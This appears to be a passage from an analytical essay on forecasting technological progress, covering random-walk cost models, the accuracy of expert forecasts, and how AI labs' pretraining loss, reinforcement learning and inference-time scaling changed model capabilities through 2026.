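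The "no change" forecast did well because the best product on the market often stays the same for years. Sood and colleagues estimated the average wait between improvements at 1.25 years for magnetic storage, 5.2 years for laser printers and almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. Three years without improvement would therefore be unusual for magnetic storage but normal for laser printers. The order of rival technologies can also reverse. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001.

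### Improvement as a random walk

A different approach is to give up on the shape of the curve and measure how wrong simple extrapolation tends to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling) and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. In a random walk, each shock is permanent, and later progress starts from the new level. With an ordinary trend line, the cost is expected to return to the line after a bad year.

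To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add $\tau$ times the average change over the past $m$ years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways: new shocks accumulate, and the estimate of the drift was off to begin with. Dividing the error by $\hat{K}$, the estimated size of the shocks, makes technologies comparable. The expected square of the result is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3} \times \tau\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m}\right)$$

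The part after the multiplication sign equals $\tau + \tau^2/m$. The $\tau$ term comes from the new shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the drift estimate, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The fraction in front accounts for estimating $K$ from a short record.

They tested the formula by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting what came next. Their data covered the costs of 53 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels, beer and a large number of industrial chemicals. Using only the five most recent yearly changes each time, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter $\theta$ for this clustering, and a value of 0.63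 matched the errors well. The variance of the forecast error is then approximately

$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)\tau\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right]$$

Solar panels are a good example. They cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and over the previous 33 years their cost had a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. The 95% band extends two standard deviations on either side of the central forecast.

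| Horizon | Central forecast | Standard deviation (log scale) | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2018) | $0.50 | 0.47 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 10 years (2023) | $0.30 | 0.73 | $0.07 to $1.29 |

Panels sold for roughly 10 to 30 cents a watt in 2023, depending on the market. That is inside the forecast band, but the top of the band is 18 times its bottom, so prices were likely to fall within it.

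Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. The errors shrank about as fast as they should if the drift never changed. If trends broke often, ignoring old data would have worked better. The data do include several clear breaks. There is also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few technologies have records long enough to test this.

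The sample probably understates how common slowdowns are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. Nuclear electricity was one of them. This test can also exclude technologies that improve for a while and then stall for long enough, which are the cases needed to study slowdowns.

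Forecasting from experience instead of time doesn't help much either. Wright's law, the main alternative, relates cost to the total number of units produced so far, so it could in principle distinguish a real slowdown from a fall in production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors were usually similar in size and direction.

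### How long a slowdown takes to show

The random-walk model has no way of identifying a break when it begins, because the first years of a real slowdown look the same as a run of bad luck. It does give an estimate of how long an observer has to wait. Suppose progress stops completely. After $n$ years the cost is $|\mu| n$ above the old trend on the logarithmic scale, while accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of $K\sqrt{n}$. The gap becomes too large to blame on luck, at the usual 5% level, when

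$$n > \left(\frac{1.645\,K}{|\mu|}\right)^2$$

If the drift only halves, the gap grows half as fast and the wait is four times as long. The table gives the waits implied by Farmer and Lafond's estimates for five technologies, rounded up to whole years.

| Technology | Drift | Shocks | Years to detect a complete stop | Years to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
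| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 1 | 4 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 2 | 8 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 | 25 |
| Magnesium | −0.04 | 0.09 | 14 | 55 |

These waits are minimums because the calculation assumes independent shocks and exact knowledge of the old trend. For solar panels, clustered shocks raise the wait for a complete stop from 7 years to 12, and uncertainty about the old trend raises it to 17. The 17-year wait agrees with Farmer and Lafond's estimate of a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With both complications included, nobody could ever confirm a halving at this level, because 33 years of noisy prices do not determine the old trend precisely enough to compare it with a new one.

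If cost follows a random walk, measuring it more often would not help detect a slowdown sooner. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the record, so 60 monthly changes give no better an estimate than five yearly changes over the same period. More frequent measurements help only when part of the noise is measurement error, which averaging can reduce.

Intel's clock speeds rose more than 750-fold in the 25 years to 2004, a drift of about 0.27 a year. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a shock size of about 0.22 for that drift. If clock speeds varied as much as costs do, a complete stop would take three to four years to confirm. The ITRS roadmap's contributors cut its clock forecasts a little over three years after Intel changed course, and someone with only the clock figures could hardly have been sure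 any sooner. But the contributors also knew about leakage and heat, and an observer who knows the cause of a slowdown does not have to wait for the statistics to confirm it.

### Do experts beat extrapolation?

Several studies have scored old published forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely to appear before the end of the century. Reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Steady exponential progress in chips may explain the difference, since a forecaster could count on cheaper computing without knowing how engineers would achieve it.

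*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts had the largest number of predictions that eventually came true, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The conclusion about experts is less secure, because they may have chosen to predict events that were more likely to happen.

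Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later led a larger study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and NASA's studies of future space technology. The researchers could establish the outcome for 435 and analyzed 423. A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so the event in a ten-year forecast could happen up to three years early or late.

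By that standard every method beat uninformed guessing, and trend analysis beat expert opinion. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones, which seems to contradict Fye and colleagues. The scoring rule may explain much of this, because it allows larger errors at longer horizons. Mullins also could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

Both studies found that events were about as likely to come early as late. Most of the new technologies covered earlier came late, including extreme ultraviolet lithography, heat-assisted disk recording and the exascale computer. Those cases probably exaggerate how often technologies are late, since people tend to write about long delays to expensive projects. Mullins's sample is selective too, because the funder picked the documents partly for their analytical rigor and the researchers could not verify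 more than 40% of the usable forecasts.

Simple extrapolation usually predicts dates and rates at least as well as expert judgment, but it can also be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond compared two forecasts for solar power. The International Energy Agency's most favorable scenario projected that solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, whereas the trend in solar capacity implied 20% of all energy use by 2027. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, so the extrapolation was far too high, and the agency's figure will probably prove too low.

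Experts have an advantage at forecasting a slowdown when they can name a limit whose cause nobody can change, as chip engineers could for leakage before 2004. An expert's general feeling that a technology is maturing is much weaker evidence, and Christensen's disk makers show that acting on this feeling can cause the slowdown they expect.

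## Did pretraining reach a plateau?

At OpenAI, pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026. At Anthropic, it fell throughout the period, somewhat faster toward the end. Neither company had published its pretraining loss over time before November 2026, so outsiders debating in 2024 and 2025 whether pretraining had stalled lacked the most relevant measurement.

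### OpenAI's loss since 2022

OpenAI tested the base models behind its releases on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 lists the results in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026).

| Date | Model | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | −0.073 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | −0.004 |
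| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | −0.005 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | −0.028 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | +0.026 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | −0.009 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | −0.005 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | −0.017 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | −0.023 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | −0.020 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | −0.045 |
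| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | −0.022 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | −0.029 |

Loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and by 0.127 in the next 11 months. Used as compressors, GPT-5.2 could store this code in about 3% less space than GPT-4, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 14% less than GPT-5.2.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the 13 released points. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, 7.1 times as steep. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

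The factor also depends heavily on whether GPT-3.5 is included. A line through only the seven points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 falls by about 0.010 a year, which would make the later fall 16 times as steep. But loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 2026 rate is only about twice that. So loss fell far faster in 2026 than in the years just before it, but the 2026 rate may not be so unusual compared with 2022. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, though.

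### Why scaling alone would predict a slowdown

Under the scaling formula given earlier, each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the loss above the floor, so each tenfold increase removes about 29% of it. If that loss starts at 0.25 and a developer increases computation tenfold every year, it falls by 0.073 in the first year and by 0.052, 0.037 and 0.026 in the next three.

For loss to fall by more each year, the developer has to increase computation at an accelerating pace or get more out of it with better methods and data. Researchers combine the two into one measure, effective computation, which is the amount an older training method would have needed to reach the same loss.

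The losses give a rough estimate of how much effective computation OpenAI added. The estimate depends on the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, which must be below 0.732 because a model has already reached that loss. It also assumes that the rate of improvement measured in 2022, mostly on web text, holds for this code.

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective computation, GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra (11 months) |
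|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 14 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 48 times |

The figures for the first period are surprisingly low. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with a public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient over those years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that rate, efficiency alone would bring a gain of almost six times in 33 months.

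Patel and Han's largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses, so their rate may not hold at OpenAI's scale. If it holds even approximately, OpenAI's ordinary releases of 2024 and 2025 either were pretrained with less computation than GPT-4 or gained little on this code from newer methods.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI did train one much larger model in this period, GPT-4.5. It came out in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, and no OpenAI release had a lower loss for a year. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, GPT-4.5's developers preferred loss to task benchmarks as their core measure.

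The lower loss brought better performance. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Neither is a reasoning model, so the comparison is fairly clean.

Still, a run of this size should have done better. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote at the time that each half step in the company's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining computation. Extrapolated from GPT-4 to ten times the computation, the formula predicts a loss of 0.79 if the floor is 0.5 and 0.82 if it is 0.6. This shortfall is the best evidence in the series for a real break in the trend, but it isn't strong because it relies on a rule of thumb for the model's size and a formula fitted to other text.

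OpenAI then returned to smaller models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the company got more from scaling the later stages of training on a smaller model. Cost was another reason, since OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o. When loss went back up to 0.902 in April 2025, OpenAI already had a better base model but was building its products on cheaper ones, so much of the flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose to release.

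### Anthropic's loss since 2023

Kaplan answered OpenAI's publication in December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. The values below come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
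| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| August, September and November 2026 | Three unreleased internal models | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so Anthropic's much lower numbers don't mean that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. For example, a loss of 1.0 per token is 0.25 per character if the average token has four characters. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the shapes are only roughly comparable, because each text has its own minimum loss and a curve flattens as it nears that minimum.

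Percentages at least remove the difference in units. Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's fell by about 1% a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's released models then improved by 9% to 10% a year up to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's improved at a rate of about 15% a year after GPT-5.2.

According to Techkoll, METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had not been flat before. The change is hard to date because 机器之心 lists no models between February 2025 and April 2026.

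The internal models make Anthropic's recent progress look even faster, with a fall of 0.013 in three months. But the chart includes them before any release and earlier models only from when customers could use them, so joining the two kinds of point exaggerates the speed-up. The eight flat months of the three Sonnet models may also mean very little, because a developer can release several models built on the same pretraining run.

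### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes an explanation that requires no new source of progress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the base model code-named Spud, released as GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which gw treats as common knowledge in the field. In gw's account the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it already had for a few progressively larger runs. By gw's estimate five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put a very large run at three or four months, so the runs could have overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis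 to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

The individual steps in OpenAI's series fit only part of this explanation. If most of the delayed research had arrived with GPT-5.5, that model should have brought the largest fall. But its fall was 0.023, less than a fifth of the total between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra brought a fall almost twice as large five months later. The larger runs would therefore have to account for most of the improvement.

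However, larger runs can also make earlier research more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which the network uses only some of its parameters for each token. This design might save about 10% of the computation in a small run but make a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. If many methods behave like this, no one can divide the 2026 improvement neatly between better algorithms and more computation.

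The end point also fits the idea of catching up. If OpenAI's loss had fallen by 6% a year from GPT-4 onward, as Anthropic's did at first, it would have reached about 0.73 in November 2026. OpenAI's internal model is at 0.732. Since the two companies use different test texts, the match may be a coincidence.

Larger training runs explain less of the improvement in models at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and often far fewer. 机器之心 reports that these include models that were the most capable of their time. Since $10^{26}$ operations is less than twice the computation for the 700-billion-parameter model in the opening example, these runs were not enormous by the standards of 2026. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. OpenAI has not published matching figures, and the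 balance between larger runs and better algorithms could be quite different there.

AI systems may also have contributed. Pachocki wrote in a footnote that most of OpenAI's speed-up in 2026 came from long-term investment in research and computation, and only part from automation. According to an OpenAI report described by 日本時事新聞, pretraining staff attributed every important idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and some said that Codex had supplied a key insight.

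More than 80% of the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra had happened by GPT-6 Astra, so ideas from AI can explain only a small part of it. The staff's answers don't rule out that AI had a larger effect by writing code and running experiments, which would let people test more of their own ideas.

### Could the shape be a measurement error?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes the test set as small.

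A small sample makes the absolute loss unreliable, but it affects comparisons between models less, because every model was tested on the same text and an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all. Random error would also produce both rises and falls, but each release after April 2025 had a lower loss than the one before.

The tokenizer is a better explanation for the flat stretch. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss about 0.028 higher. That is slightly more than the table's whole fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so the real improvement could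 have been about twice as large.

However, a new tokenizer cannot plausibly explain the fall from 0.888 to 0.761 in 2026. It would have had to split the code into about 17% more tokens, which would make the model slower and more expensive to run.

Ord also criticizes the choice of text. Recent models train on more code, so they might improve on OpenAI's code without predicting other text any better. Similarly, Patel and Han avoided loss because loss on a fixed text is a poor way to compare models with different training data. Ivanov checked Ord's point on 19 open models and found that, after correcting for tokenizers, their losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell closely together. Ivanov concluded that the choice of code probably doesn't matter much. The agreement was weaker for some individual datasets, though, and one company's code is more like an individual dataset than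 like Ivanov's mixtures.

Some other evidence suggests that the fall was real. OpenAI's internal attempts at unsolved mathematics problems began to succeed in quick succession after it switched to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, according to Pachocki, although later training must have helped too. However, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which could have kept scores rising while loss was flat.

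### What would settle the question

The chart of loss against training computation that Raschka wants would help most, because the main explanations predict different patterns on it.

| Explanation | Where the models would fall |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped scaling, then resumed | All on one curve, with most models of 2024 and 2025 close to GPT-4 in computation |
| Methods and data improved | Models of 2026 below the curve for older ones at the same computation |
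| Returns from pretraining broke down for a time | Models of 2024 and 2025 above the older curve |

To test for an artifact, researchers could repeat the measurements on several kinds of text and divide by bytes instead of tokens. The charts can't be used to determine how much AI contributed to the better methods, which would require records of who proposed and carried out each change. Developers would also have to train old and new recipes at several sizes to separate the effects of algorithms from those of scale. Davidson urges AI companies to publish data on how their algorithmic gains vary with scale.

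The next releases will be a simpler test. If 2026 was a burst of catching up, the decline should slow once the backlog is gone. At METR's rate for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two or three months. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half. A pause would be ambiguous evidence if a company chose it, as Anthropic did in late November when it announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

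### Which kind of plateau fits

A shortage of data or computation does not fit what OpenAI and Anthropic did. OpenAI had enough of both for GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and then built its products on smaller models. Anthropic kept lowering its models' loss with training runs of moderate size.

Anthropic's record from 2023 to early 2025 looks like ordinary diminishing returns. It has too few flat months to establish a lasting slowdown, and reused base models could easily explain those months.

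OpenAI's released models plateaued on this measure from March 2023 to December 2025. This was probably mostly due to a failure or a decision not to scale, plus some distortion from the tokenizer. Given GPT-4.5, returns may also have been worse than the formula predicts. If so, the problem was temporary, since loss later fell much further.

There is little sign of the remaining kind of plateau, in which loss improves but task performance does not. GPT-4.5 outscored GPT-4o, and 2026 models outscored their predecessors. However, the capability indices show no speed-up to match the faster improvement in OpenAI's loss.

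So Raschka is right that pretraining as a method had not plateaued. But a forecaster who predicted in 2024 that OpenAI's next few releases would gain little from pretraining would also have been right.

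## What did reinforcement learning and inference-time scaling add, and what limits them?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later. Their pretraining losses are almost equal, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly larger than that. o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

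The table compares five OpenAI models. Anthropic's scores come from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's scores, which differ slightly.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
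| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.902 | | 137.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Long reasoning probably accounts for only part of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, yet it scores almost nine points above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, which is about half of that gap. It also matches GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was much larger. Better training after pretraining, perhaps on text written by reasoning models, could explain GPT-4.1's scores.

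The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base model as its ordinary model, V3, and released R1 less than a month after V3. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index and V3 scores 133.1. Judging by all these pairs, the early rounds of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added roughly 7 to 14 points, while the best models without reasoning gained only about 6 points a year.

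### How checkable tasks produce long reasoning

*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a best guess at how OpenAI made these models. The company probably started from its base models in about 2023 or 2024 and combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality examples.

DeepSeek published far more detail. In an experiment called R1-Zero it used no worked examples of reasoning at all. The model attempted each mathematics or programming question 16 times, and simple programs checked the final answers and their format. The size of the adjustment for attempt $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

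$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, which makes the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely.

Attempts that split a problem into steps, checked a result or went back after a mistake were right more often, so training reinforced those behaviors. Over the run, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, although nothing in the procedure required long answers. The success rate on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

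Long answers help partly because a model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about two operations per active parameter. With 100 billion active parameters, a 200-token reply uses $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and a 20,000-token reply uses $4 \times 10^{15}$. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model use the extra computation on a hard problem.

### How the three ways of scaling depend on one another

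Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts can partly substitute for each other. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of solving it at least once, and the user needs some way to recognize the right answer. Training that raises the success rate to 50% gives the same chance in one attempt.

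In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions that it could already find. Their trained models beat the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. The limit that the Tsinghua group found may therefore apply mainly to short training runs.

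Even if reinforcement learning can add new abilities, it is more productive with a better base model. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities ran the same training procedure on a model with 8 billion parameters and on a much larger one. The larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. They also found that allowing longer answers during training slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Kaplan adds that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so developers can judge the starting point before they pay for the later stages.

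### The break of 2024

Across the industry, the change appears as a bend in the capability trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the bend by fitting two straight lines that meet. The best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the April bend. But two lines that have to meet cannot show a sudden jump, so a jump in September could make the bend appear earlier.

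In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI allowed for a jump. It studied four measures: its main index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The mathematics index estimates each model's ability $\theta$ together with each question's difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$, using

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

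A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Harder questions can extend the scale, so the index keeps working after models score near the maximum on older benchmarks.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record. It scored each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. For three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not determine the growth rate precisely.

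WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that reinforcement learning has focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily go undetected. Still, the three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

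Epoch also points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months. The trend lines therefore cannot show how much each change contributed.

### One speed-up per company?

The industry-wide trend also hides a difference between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of posts begun that year, argued in late 2026 that the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast and pulled ahead, so for a while its trend was the industry's trend. Anthropic's scores showed no break in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If both changes had affected the whole industry, progress would now be four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's break was just the gain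 from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late.

METR instead attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's capabilities to AI systems doing AI research. It estimates that these capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

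Epoch's scores support nostalgebraist's description fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then at a rate of about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But 7.5 of the earlier points came in four months, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with extended reasoning. Anthropic had therefore already gained once from reasoning by early 2025, and the later acceleration would have to come from much more of the same training.

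A late catch-up should produce a faster but steady rate of progress, whereas research help from AI should keep raising the rate as the models improve. OpenAI's staff also use coding agents, yet its index scores showed no matching break in late 2025, which favors nostalgebraist's explanation. But METR had internal data from Anthropic that outsiders lack, so public scores alone may not settle the question.

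### Do newer models use extra tokens better?

OpenAI's record shows the opposite puzzle, because its index scores did not speed up along with its pretraining in 2026. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed the explanation mentioned earlier, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. According to Techkoll, they think the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied over time at OpenAI. METR published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less than its reports.

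In a made-up example, two models each solve 40% of a set of problems when limited to 1,000 tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 percentage points for one model and 15 for the other, so with 100,000 tokens they solve 50% and 70%. Their losses could be identical, and a benchmark with no token limit would show only the large gap.

Epoch's scores allow a rough check, because OpenAI sells Pro versions of some models that spend more computation on each answer.

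| Model | Release | Extra points for the Pro version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3.0 |

The gain from extra computation seems to have grown, which fits the idea that models differ in how well they use it. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so only the direction of the series is informative. The growth is also hard to reconcile with METR's explanation. If loss fell faster in 2026 while models kept getting better at using extra tokens, the index should have risen faster. The two trends could cancel out only if progress in token use slowed just as pretraining recovered.

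A direct test would give models the same token limits and compare their scores at each limit. If METR's researchers are right, models with equal loss should perform about equally at low limits and differ at high ones. GPT-4.1 may be a counterexample, because it isn't a reasoning model but beat GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. However, it may also write longer answers.

### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

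Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve, unlike pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for an hour, and fitted the success rate $R$ on a held-out set of problems to

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to achieve half the possible gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises.

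For example, a model that starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$, reaches 45% at the midpoint and 57% with ten times as much computation. Another tenfold increase takes it only to 59.7%.

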